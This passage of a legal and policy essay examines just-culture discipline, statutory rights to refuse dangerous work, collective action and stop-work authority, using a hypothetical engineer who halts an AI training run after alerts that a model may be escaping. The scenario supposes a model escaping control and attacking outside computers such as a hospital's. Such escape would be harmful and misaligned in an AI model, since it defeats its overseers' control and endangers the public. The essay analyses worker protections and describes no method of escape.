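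Dekker thinks definitions don't remove that power. He examined a long definition of negligence from aviation guidance and found that anyone applying it had to settle other questions, such as what the normal standard is, how far below it someone fell and what a prudent person would do. A manager who has just missed a launch date would have to answer the same questions about the engineer, and might well decide that a prudent person would have checked the server labels first.

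Marx's own experience supports this objection. When his firm asked hospital staff about a nurse and a doctor who had each failed to clean their hands, the staff had "radically different" views of what should follow. He also accepted that the local culture decides what counts as reckless. Surgical teams take a time-out before an operation to confirm details such as its site. If a hospital stops enforcing the time-out, skipping it gradually comes to count as at-risk, a less serious category than reckless.

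Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the chain of command handle incidents, so that the employee's direct manager isn't necessarily the first to respond. He would also abolish financial and professional penalties after an incident and tell staff in advance what normally happens. At an AI developer, the safety department would then be the first to review a decision to halt a run, instead of the person responsible for finishing the run on time.

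In later work, Dekker developed a restorative version of just culture, in which an organisation asks who has been hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and what punishment fits. After the engineer's false alarm, her colleagues have lost two days and need an explanation, and she may need public support from her manager. The team responsible for the server labels needs to fix them. This process could help her reputation among colleagues, which no statute protects. But it relies on good faith, so it is a weak defence against an employer who has already decided to dismiss her.

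Reason and Marx reply persuasively that some line is unavoidable. Marx knew of no organisation, even among those that called themselves blame-free, that would not discipline someone for recklessly endangering others. Reason added that front-line workers usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and that dismissing them protects the colleagues they endanger. If an employer does not publish a line, managers will still draw one, and staff will learn where it is only after crossing it.

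Dekker doesn't reject the principle of just culture, and the two sides are less opposed than they seem. The engineer needs both a written rule she can read before she acts and a judge with no stake in the training run. When she halts a run, the choice of judge may matter more than the rule, because so much depends on what the judge considers reasonable.

### Prosecution and the Kentucky law

An employer's promise about blame doesn't bind a prosecutor. The *European Just Culture Declaration*, a non-binding text on the website of ATCEUC, an air traffic controllers' union body, applies only within organisations and doesn't override national courts. Darby recounts Dekker's example of a Boeing 747 captain who almost struck a hotel on his approach to Heathrow, then climbed away. Nobody was hurt, but a court fined him £1,500 for negligently endangering the aircraft and its passengers, and his airline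 demoted him.

The best-known American case involved RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017, she meant to give a 75-year-old patient the sedative Versed. When she couldn't find it in the automated drug cabinet, she used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake promptly. The hospital dismissed her, the state nursing board later revoked her licence, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

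ECRI lists taking drugs by override outside an emergency as at-risk behaviour, for which the recommended response is coaching. Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored too many warnings for her conduct to be an honest mistake. But on the homicide charge, the jury rejected reckless homicide and chose the lesser offence of criminal negligence, which covers people who should have seen a serious risk but didn't. A court can therefore convict someone for a death without finding that they consciously disregarded a risk, as Marx's scheme requires for discipline.

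The case alarmed nurses well beyond Tennessee. In 2024, Kentucky passed House Bill 159, which gives health care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused in providing care. It excludes gross negligence and wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct, a limit similar to the one in the European definition. Dekker's objection applies to this law too, because a Kentucky prosecutor could still charge a nurse in Vaught's position by arguing that her negligence was gross. The immunity also doesn't stop a hospital from dismissing her, and it doesn't cover workers outside health care, such as engineers.

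Under New Zealand's Civil Aviation Act 2023, the director of the aviation regulator may take enforcement action against someone who reported an event only if the public interest in acting outweighs the damage to future reporting. But the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, says that death or serious injury becomes a significant factor in its response, so the outcome can still affect how it treats the person responsible.

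### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have used just-culture rules long enough for researchers to look for results. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects staff surveys that hospitals submit voluntarily (AHRQ, *SOPS Hospital Database*). Its latest published report, *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024), covers 445 hospitals.

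Only 64 percent of the 284,036 respondents gave positive answers about how their hospital responds to error, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The questions covered whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, support them and emphasise learning. More than 80 percent said staff work together as an effective team, so the low score doesn't just reflect general unhappiness at work.

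The result may be too favourable for American hospitals as a whole, because those that volunteer their data may care more about safety than others do. In 2018, 47 percent of answers on non-punitive response to error were positive, but that earlier version of the survey used different questions, so the two figures don't show a trend. AHRQ arranged to collect new data in June 2026, according to HASC's notice to hospitals, *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), so newer results should follow.

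*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared hospitals that had adopted just culture with those that hadn't. The AHRQ survey, which measures how staff feel about blame, doesn't separate the two groups. Edwards surveyed hospitals about just culture and about clinical peer review, in which clinicians assess each other's work, and compared the answers with public quality ratings and AHRQ's survey data. Of the 270 hospitals that responded, 211 had adopted just culture. More than half reported a positive impact and 27 percent saw no apparent effect, according to HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*.

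Although the hospitals viewed just culture favourably, Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that Edwards found no correlation between just culture and published safety measures beyond what chance would produce. Peer review also had no greater impact in hospitals that had adopted just culture than in those that hadn't. The 33 hospitals that rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive had somewhat better peer review, but this may be because well-run hospitals are better at both.

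This is weak evidence that just culture fails, because only 59 hospitals in the comparison had not adopted it, and many things besides blame affect a hospital's safety ratings. It is stronger evidence that adopting the policy isn't enough. When ECRI's staff ask hospitals whether they have a just culture, they often get a quick yes, even where they have seen that the hospital doesn't. They find that disciplinary policies in particular often treat every knowing breach of a rule as reckless.

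## The legal right to refuse dangerous work, alone or together

An employer can break its own just-culture policy or read it narrowly, but a statutory right to refuse dangerous work binds the employer even if it disagrees with the employee. The broadest such right in American safety law comes from a regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers most private employers, including AI developers. The regulation protects employees who keep themselves out of danger, but does little for those who stop an operation to protect others.

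### Two maintenance workers in Ohio

The leading case on the regulation is the US Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught whatever fell off. Maintenance workers cleared the screen, usually standing on its iron frame but sometimes stepping onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. The company started fitting heavier mesh in 1973. On June 28, 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh, and Whirlpool then banned its maintenance staff from standing on the screen or the frame.

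Two of the maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent on July 7. Two days later they asked the safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the Act. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number, and Deemer contacted the agency that day. On the next night's shift, their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on a section of old mesh, apparently in breach of the company's ban. They refused, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

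The Act forbids employers to punish anyone for using a right it grants, but it doesn't expressly grant a right to refuse work. Fluegel (1979) described the resulting gap in *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work*. An employer couldn't punish an employee for asking for an inspection, but she had no express protection if she stayed away from the danger until the inspector came. The Labor Department sued Whirlpool under a regulation it had issued to try to close this gap.

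Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected the idea. Before passing the Act, Congress dropped a proposal to keep paying workers who stayed away from toxic substances, and another to let Labor Department officials shut down a plant in an emergency. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument in an earlier case, reasoning that employees shouldn't have a power that Congress had withheld from inspectors.

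The justices unanimously upheld the regulation, partly because it gave nobody the power to halt a plant's operations. Employees could keep themselves out of danger, but they couldn't order the employer to fix the hazard or "clear the dangerous workplace of others". The regulation also didn't require employers to pay people for work they refused. The Court warned that an employee who relies on the regulation risks a reprimand or dismissal if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

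### The conditions for a protected refusal

The regulation, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, has the same wording as the version the Court upheld. It begins with the general rule that employees have no right to walk off the job because conditions may be unsafe, since the employer will ordinarily correct a hazard and employees can ask for an inspection if it does not. The exception for urgent danger has five conditions, which Garrahan (2016) set out in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* when she directed OSHA's whistleblower programme.

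The first condition is that the employee reasonably fears death or serious injury. The fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have reached the same conclusion, so a false alarm can qualify. The engineer in the example put the chance of a real escape at one in five, and a worker would be reasonable to stay off a ladder that had a one in five chance of collapsing. But the regulation concerns an employee who would be "subjecting himself" to the danger, and the engineer works in an office. If the model escapes and disables a hospital's computers, patients may die, but she is no more at risk than anyone else, so her claim fails this condition however good her evidence is. It could meet the condition if the model controlled machinery near her, such as robots in a laboratory.

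Garrahan's memo describes a worker who refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless somebody helped him avoid pedestrians and colleagues. OSHA eventually dismissed his complaint because he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. The memo doesn't explain the decision further, but he was afraid for people outside the machine.

The refusal must also be in good faith, which OSHA's advice page for employees, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, explains as a genuine belief that an imminent danger exists. The engineer thought a monitoring fault was four times as likely as an escape, so her employer might argue that she didn't believe in the danger. She could reply that a one in five chance of grave harm is itself a danger, but OSHA's guidance doesn't set a minimum probability. OSHA's documents are also inconsistent about urgency, because under the checklist for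 investigators attached to Garrahan's memo, the risk "need not be 'imminent'".

The third condition is that the employee had no reasonable alternative. Investigators check whether she could have done a different task, or done the same task more safely. Suppose the engineer could have closed the model's route to outside machines by disconnecting the run from the rest of the company's network, while leaving the chips working. Her employer could then argue that she didn't need to stop the run.

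The condition that causes the most trouble is that there must have been too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, such as an OSHA inspection. Some investigators had taken this to mean that a worker must always call OSHA before refusing, and Garrahan corrected them. In one case, an employer fired a labourer about ten minutes after assigning him to a forklift that he said he had never learned to drive. OSHA had dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency, without finding out whether he'd had time to call.

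The engineer has a good answer if the alerts appear suddenly at night and she acts within minutes, but a weaker one if they have recurred for a week. Fluegel reported that OSHA's manual in 1979 called for an inspection within 24 hours of most reports of imminent danger. An OSHA inspector could do little about a model sending requests to other people's computers, but the regulation also mentions help from other public agencies responsible for safety, so her employer could argue that she should have called the state office that receives reports of AI incidents.

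An employee who has time to call an agency may still not have time to get the danger removed. An OSHA inspector can't close a workplace and has to ask the Labor Department to seek a court order. After the death at the Whirlpool plant, OSHA cited the company and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave Whirlpool another six months to fix the screen.

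Finally, the employee must have asked the employer, where possible, to correct the danger, and the employer must have failed to do so. The engineer meets this condition if she phones the director in charge and he doesn't answer, or if he answers and tells her to ignore the alerts. She might not meet it if she stops the run before phoning him.

OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year, and 138 in 2015, because it judged that the law didn't protect the refusal. These were under 4 percent of the retaliation complaints it closed administratively under the Act. But the agency's reviewers discussed the test for protected refusals more than any other substantive issue, and about 22 percent of the cases before them in 2014 involved a possible mistake in applying it. If the agency's investigators often misapplied the test, an employee can hardly be sure of applying it correctly during an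 emergency.

Garrahan also told investigators to look for other protected acts, because a worker who refuses a task has often complained about it first. A complaint about unsafe conditions can be protected even if the refusal is not. This helps the engineer less than it would a factory worker, because her complaint was mainly about a danger to people outside the company.

Section 6311 of California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse work that would violate a safety standard and create a "real and apparent hazard" to them or their fellow employees. It also doesn't cover hazards only to the public, though the state separately protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity.

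Refusing to work wouldn't stop a dangerous training run, because the run continues after the engineer goes home. To stop it, she has to give a command, and a right to withhold her own work doesn't cover that.

### Drivers, seamen and railway workers

In some industries, a worker may refuse in order to protect the public. OSHA, which administers more than twenty laws against retaliation, publishes a comparison of the refusal rights that arise most often:

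| Law | Whose danger counts | Other refusals protected | Must the worker first seek a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | The employee's own | None in this test | Where possible |
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act (commercial drivers) | The driver's or the public's | Driving that would break a federal safety, health or security rule | Yes |
| Seaman's Protection Act | The seaman's, other seamen's or the public's | None in this test | Yes |
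| Federal Railroad Safety Act and National Transit Systems Security Act | Not limited to the employee in OSHA's summary | Breaking a federal safety or security rule; authorising the use of hazardous equipment, track or structures | Must notify the employer where possible, in cases of danger |

Seven other laws on OSHA's list protect employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate those laws. The US Supreme Court noted in Whirlpool's case that Congress also meant the 1977 mine safety law to protect miners who refuse to work in conditions they believe are unsafe or unhealthy.

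A truck driver with failing brakes would pass the test that the engineer fails, because danger to the people he might hit counts as well as danger to himself. He must still show that a reasonable person would have seen a real danger and that he asked his employer to fix the brakes.

The railway right comes closest to protecting employees who stop other people's work. An employee who inspects track can refuse to authorise its use if it presents an imminent danger, and every train that would have used it then has to wait. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by making a training run stop automatically unless an engineer approves it at set intervals. But none of these transport laws covers AI developers, so the engineer's protection for refusing would have to come from the company's rules or a new statute.

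### Canada, Britain and the European Union

The Canada Labour Code, which applies to federally regulated industries such as banking and railways, deals with the uncertainty in stages. An employee who refuses dangerous work must report it to the employer, which investigates in her presence. If they disagree, the workplace's safety committee or representative investigates, and a government official can then decide whether the danger exists.

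The employee may keep refusing until the official decides. If the official finds no danger, she must return to work, but she can appeal. The employer may discipline her only after the process ends, and only if it can show that she wilfully abused the right. A Canadian employee who makes an honest mistake is therefore better protected than an American one, who can lose protection if a court finds her fear unreasonable. The right covers only dangers to the employee herself or to another employee. Most private companies come under provincial laws, several of which use similar stages.

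British law goes further in protecting employees who stop dangerous work. Under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is that the employee left a workplace, or refused to return to it, because of a danger. She must have reasonably believed that the danger was serious and imminent, and it must be one she couldn't reasonably have been expected to avert. The section also protects an employee who took "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from such a danger. Section 44 gives similar protection against penalties short of dismissal.

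Stopping a machine can be an appropriate step. "Other persons" can include the public. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that the section could cover danger to customers.

A tribunal must judge the steps by all the circumstances, including what the employee knew and the advice available to her at the time. If the example engineer worked in London, her claim wouldn't fail just because a server was later found to be mislabelled. She would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent, which is hard with an estimate of one in five and no evidence of what the model was doing to outside machines. A tribunal might also doubt that a section on health and safety covers an intrusion into someone else's computers if nobody's health was at stake. Her employer would have a defence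 if her response was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for it. Even so, she would have an arguable claim in London for an act that the American safety regulation doesn't cover at all.

Article 8 of the European Union's Directive 89/391, a 1989 law on safety at work, protects workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. Employers must also make sure that workers who can't contact their immediate superior can take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others. Taking such steps must not put a worker at any disadvantage unless she acted carelessly or negligently.

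This rule fits better than any of the American ones when an engineer can't reach the director at night. It helps her less if the director answers and tells her to let the run continue. Directives take effect through national laws, so her rights would also depend on the country where she worked.

### Refusing together

American employees have more protection when they act as a group. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". They don't need a union, and two people can be enough.

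The best-known example is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). On a bitterly cold day in January 1959, the furnace failed at a machine shop in Baltimore. Seven non-union workers walked out, and the company fired them under a rule against leaving without permission. The Supreme Court ruled the firings unlawful. It added that the law protected the walkout whether or not their decision to leave was reasonable.

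This protects someone worried about a false alarm much better than the refusal regulation does. Deemer and Cornwell had to show that a reasonable person would have feared the screen. A group that walks out over a safety problem at work generally doesn't have to meet that test, so two engineers who left a laboratory together because they suspected a gas leak would normally keep their protection even if there turned out to be no gas.

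Section 7 gives much less protection to an engineer who stops a training run alone and on her own account, because her act isn't concerted. A union contract can change that. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver acting alone had refused to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union contract gave drivers a right to refuse unsafe vehicles, and the Court accepted that a worker who reasonably and honestly invokes such a right is engaged in concerted activity.

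Employees who act as a group must still use a protected method. Section 7 allows them to withhold their labour, but courts have not extended it to workers who take over the employer's property, or who stay at work and get paid while refusing selected tasks. Two engineers who walked out over the alerts would leave the model running. If they instead used the company's systems to shut it down, the company could argue that they had gone beyond a strike.

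The dispute must also relate to working conditions. Disputes over a cold machine shop or a fear of injury at work clearly do. A dispute over a fear that the company's product will harm the public may not, even though the employees are members of the public too.

Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, workers who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not legally on strike. The section therefore protects unionised workers whose contract forbids strikes, but the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger in *Gateway Coal v. Mine Workers* (1974). The section would matter to AI staff only if they had such a contract.

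Supervisors have no rights under section 7. The Act defines a supervisor, whatever their job title, as someone who has the authority to do any one of several listed things in the employer's interest, using independent judgement. The list includes hiring, disciplining or assigning work to other employees, and responsibly directing them. If the example engineer leads a night team and decides who investigates which alert, the company could argue that she is a supervisor. The courts also exclude managers who shape and carry out company policy. These exclusions may remove protection from many of the senior people with the most influence over a training run.

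Enforcement is weak even for workers the Act covers. Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that the penalties for illegally firing workers who organise are so light that they hardly exist. She favours stronger unions, but she is describing a feature of the statute that an AI developer's lawyers would also know about.

### Organising among AI staff in 2026

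The most advanced union drive at a frontier developer is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members there voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, the unions wanted to represent about 1,000 staff, but the staff as a whole had not voted. The members' main grievance was the military use of Google's AI. They asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU also described plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

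Google declined later that month to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, but offered to meet them through ACAS, a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff on both sides.

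By December 1, organisers were preparing for a vote among some 1,200 staff. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers wanted a collective agreement to include the right to refuse certain projects. Winning the vote wouldn't guarantee that right. Compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could decline to negotiate about which projects staff may refuse. A right to refuse military projects wouldn't protect someone who stops a training run unless the agreement also covered halts.

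American AI staff have organised less formally. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta discussed his warning in group chats and at private dinners, and some urged executives to pause development. That week, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

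Other campaigns have had a clearer link to working conditions. Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records how employees use their computers to train AI models. An American group protesting against being monitored at work would have a much easier case under section 7 than one protesting against military contracts.

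### Bargaining power in place of law

In late 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI researchers hardly need these laws. An employer can replace striking baristas, but skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would rather negotiate than lose a dozen. He estimated that good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and said that firing strikers would make national news. He concluded that researchers could even strike over safety issues unrelated to their working conditions, because the company would be reluctant to use its legal right to fire them.

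Alexander also thought many safety issues do have such a link. Staffing levels on safety teams and protections for whistleblowers affect people's jobs directly. So does recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because it would automate the researchers' work. He conceded that a general fear of AI destroying the world probably wouldn't count as a dispute over working conditions, since such a catastrophe would harm everyone else as much as the employees.

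The argument is strongest for a large group of people whom the company can't replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the example engineer would cost $2 million, and that her manager expects her to call two more false alarms at $3 million each. The company would then save $4 million by dismissing her. But if her eleven colleagues would resign in protest, dismissing her would mean spending $24 million on twelve replacements to avoid $6 million in losses. Being hard to replace protects her only if other people will leave with her, and she can't know whether they will when the alerts appear.

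Past disputes at Google suggest that this leverage is unreliable. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work, but Google signed a deal for it anyway. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018.

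Alexander could answer that most of those people weren't scarce AI researchers. But scarcity didn't protect the three safety researchers who, he reported, were fired by OpenAI in October 2026 over accusations of leaking that he considered probably false. A union might have made the company more careful, as he suggested, though three people are far fewer than the dozens he had in mind.

The statute also limits his plan, so employees would have to rely partly on their bargaining power. In one of his examples, employees at OpenAI jointly refuse to build a type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. If they kept doing the rest of their jobs, the company could treat this as an unprotected refusal of selected tasks. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they stopped all work over a related working condition, but Alexander acknowledged that a company may replace strikers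 during the strike. The most valuable researchers are often team leaders, who may count as supervisors and therefore have no protection.

His most ambitious proposal is for staff at rival companies to agree that neither side will build such a model. According to the Irish Times article, executives have been afraid that agreeing on a slowdown themselves would break competition law. Unions face less antitrust scrutiny when they negotiate. Alexander admitted that this proposal might be borderline legal, especially if the demand was purely political. He was willing to accept the risk, partly because human-level AI might arrive before a court case ended. A slow case may suit a campaigner, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs her job back.

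Lovely and Alexander both thought that AI researchers should use their leverage soon, because their own work may eventually make them replaceable. Employees who aren't supervisors could campaign together for a written rule on stopping training runs before any of them has to stop one. They would have a good claim to protection under section 7, because whether an employer may discipline someone for stopping a run is a question about the terms of her job, even if the danger that made her stop it is mainly to the public.

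## Authority to halt other people's work, and how often it is used

Norway, Sweden and Australia have laws that let a safety representative stop colleagues' dangerous work. Safety representatives are workers whom their colleagues or a trade union choose to speak for them on health and safety. In the United States, federal rules give stop-work authority to everyone on an offshore oil rig and to workers at Department of Energy sites. The rules differ most in how a halt ends and in who pays for a mistaken one.

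| Rule | Who may halt work | On what grounds | Who decides on restarting | Liability for the employer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Working Environment Act, section 6-3 | Safety representative | She considers employees to be in immediate danger that nothing else can avert | Labour Inspection Authority | None |
| Sweden, Work Environment Act, chapter 6, section 7 | Safety representative | Immediate and serious danger to an employee, with no immediate remedy from the employer | Representative and employer if they agree, otherwise the Work Environment Authority | None |
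| Australia, model Work Health and Safety Act, section 85 | Trained safety representative, for her own work group | Reasonable concern about a serious and imminent risk to a worker | Not specified; either side can call an inspector | None if she acted in good faith |
| US offshore oil, 30 CFR 250.1930 | Everyone on the facility | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The company's designated person on the facility | Not mentioned |
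| US Energy Department sites, 10 CFR 851.20 | Every worker | Employees exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard | Left to the contractor's procedures | Not mentioned |

### How a halt runs in Norway and Sweden

Suppose a safety representative in a Norwegian shipyard sees a fraying cable on a crane above twenty welders. Under the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, she may halt only as much work as she thinks necessary, so she can clear the area below the crane but has to leave the rest of the yard running. She must tell the employer without delay what she has halted and why. If the manager thinks the cable is sound, he has to wait for the inspectorate before he can order the welders back. If its inspectors agree with him, the shipyard still pays for the lost hours.

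The Norwegian test depends on what the representative considers dangerous, and the section doesn't require her belief to be reasonable. The American test for refusing dangerous work is stricter, because an employee can lose her protection if a court later finds her fear unreasonable. A Norwegian representative who halted work in bad faith, without believing anyone was in danger, would probably not be immune.

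Under the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977), a representative normally has to go to the employer first and can order a halt only if the employer doesn't provide an immediate remedy. She can also halt work that someone is doing alone, if safety requires it, and work that continues in breach of a regulator's ban. Her order covers both agency staff and the employer's own staff.

When a safety representative in Sweden stops work, the next step depends on whether the employer agrees that it is dangerous, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. An employer who agrees fixes the danger, preferably together with the representative, and work resumes once she agrees that it is safe. Nobody needs to contact the authority. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace that day or the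 next but sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either bans the work or lets the employer restart it at once. Both sides then have three weeks to appeal to a court.

The employer can't recover the cost of the halt from the representative. Pappers, the paper workers' union, reprints the immunity clause on the form its representatives use to record a halt, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024).

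Unlike many company stop-work policies, Swedish law allows safety representatives to halt dangerous work but doesn't require them to. According to *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from Sweden's trade union confederation, LO, a representative who should have halted dangerous work but didn't is not liable for damages. The Labour Court established this in 2001, and the Act's preparatory documents describe halting as a right without a corresponding duty.

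Employers may not hinder a representative or give her worse conditions because of her appointment. An employer who does so owes her damages, which can include compensation for non-financial harm, though a court may reduce them. She must give notice of her claim within four months. Her power to halt work and these protections start only when the employer has been told of her appointment or notice has reached the workplace, so a worker can't appoint herself during an emergency.

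### Australia's more cautious version

Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025) is a template that takes effect only where a state or territory adopts it, as most have. It requires more of a health and safety representative before she can direct workers to stop. She must have completed her training, which in New South Wales is an accredited five-day course, according to SafeWork NSW. She must also consult the employer and try to settle the matter first, unless the risk is too serious and immediate to wait, in which case she must consult as soon as she can afterwards. In Queensland she normally has to give the direction in a written notice, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Ceasing unsafe work*.

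Workers who stop at her direction must stay available for other suitable work. If the two sides can't agree on a restart, either can ask the regulator to send an inspector to help resolve the dispute. Unlike Norway's law, the part of the bill on halts doesn't keep the work stopped until the inspector decides.

Australian law makes more provision for absent representatives. A deputy can act when the representative is away. If a work group faces a serious and imminent risk and neither its representative nor its deputy can be found, a representative from a neighbouring group can act instead. These provisions may matter more than the details of the legal test when a danger appears at night.

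Safe Work Australia's definition of retaliation also covers a company that refuses to hire someone because she used her powers as a representative in an earlier job. Most of the other protections do not cover this. The refusal is a crime only if her use of those powers was the company's dominant reason. She can also bring a civil case.

### Stop-work authority for everyone on a rig

The American offshore rule, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, requires an operator's procedures to give all personnel, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work in the face of imminent danger. It does not provide for an elected representative. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure it stops in an orderly way. Operators must teach the procedure to new staff and review it at every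 safety meeting.

Each facility also has someone with "ultimate work authority", who makes the final decisions about operations there. That person can end the halt after deciding that there is no imminent danger, and must record the decision in writing. On an American rig, the employer's designee therefore settles a disputed halt, whereas in Norway or Sweden the dispute goes to the state. The federal offshore safety regulator can fine an operator whose procedures fall short, or begin disqualifying it from operating. The stop-work section itself doesn't give a dismissed worker a way to get her job back.

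Under the rule for contractors at Energy Department sites, workers have the right to halt work without reprisal, but according to FindLaw's text of the rule, they must use it in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the contractor's approved procedures. A worker whose alarm proves false could therefore have to argue that the halt was justifiable. The Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), a poster for employees, lists the right to "stop work in imminently dangerous conditions" without that qualification beside it.

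None of these rules would cover the example engineer, even if she were a safety representative in one of these countries. The Norwegian, Swedish and Australian laws, like the American refusal regulation, concern danger to workers, not to the public. The Australian power also only lets a representative tell people to stop working, which would not stop a training run already under way.

The offshore rule comes closer because its definition of danger includes significant harm to land, air, the sea and the "human environment". People on a rig may halt work to prevent an oil spill even if it would injure none of them. A rule for AI developers could combine this wider range of harms with the outside decision-maker and the immunity in the Nordic laws.

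### How often people halt work

Official counts can't show how often Swedish representatives halt work. A halt that the employer accepts doesn't have to be referred to the authority, so the authority sees mostly disputed cases. A fall in those cases would be as hard to interpret as a fall in error reports, and could also mean that employers were accepting halts more readily.

Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) uses figures from the unions to put the number of safety representatives, who hold this power in Sweden, at about 96,000. Between 2012 and 2020, their number fell by about 15 percent in the unions that belong to LO, which mainly represent manual workers, and rose in white-collar unions. Sweden was therefore losing representatives in many of the jobs with potentially fatal hazards, such as cranes and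 chemicals.

Many of the safety representatives who remain see serious dangers. For *Skyddsombudsundersökning 2025*, Wrangborg (2025) surveyed the safety representatives of Sweden's transport workers' union, and 683 of the 1,187 who received the questionnaire answered. Twenty-one percent said their area had risks of serious or even fatal accidents, and another 48 percent said it had such risks to some extent. Eighteen percent said their employer had hindered their safety work, and another 15 percent said this happened sometimes. In waste collection and recycling, a quarter said they had been hindered.

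The union has an interest in showing that its representatives need more support, and representatives with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. A risk of serious accidents somewhere in an area doesn't mean that anyone there should have halted a job that day. But the survey shows how employers can weaken the power to halt work without openly punishing its use. Twenty percent of the representatives didn't get the time they needed for the role, and 12 percent weren't told about near misses, which could leave them unaware of dangerous work they would need to halt.

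For *A Study of Safety Intervention*, Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 2,600 employees in several industries. The employees said they stepped in about two out of five times when they noticed an unsafe act or condition. The true rate could be lower, because people tend to remember their own conduct favorably and Ragain and his colleagues are consultants who train companies to intervene. Most of these interventions were also probably much smaller than a halt, such as telling a colleague to put on a harness.

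The water-utility repair crews that Havinga and colleagues followed gave up repair jobs far more readily, so the low rate doesn't hold for all workers.

### The Transocean survey

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, commissioned a review of its safety culture in early 2010. Reviewers from Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and offshore installations, surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs. They were on the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16. On April 20, oil and gas burst from the well the rig was drilling for BP and exploded, killing 11 people.

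The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that about 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fifteen percent thought there weren't always enough people to do the work safely.

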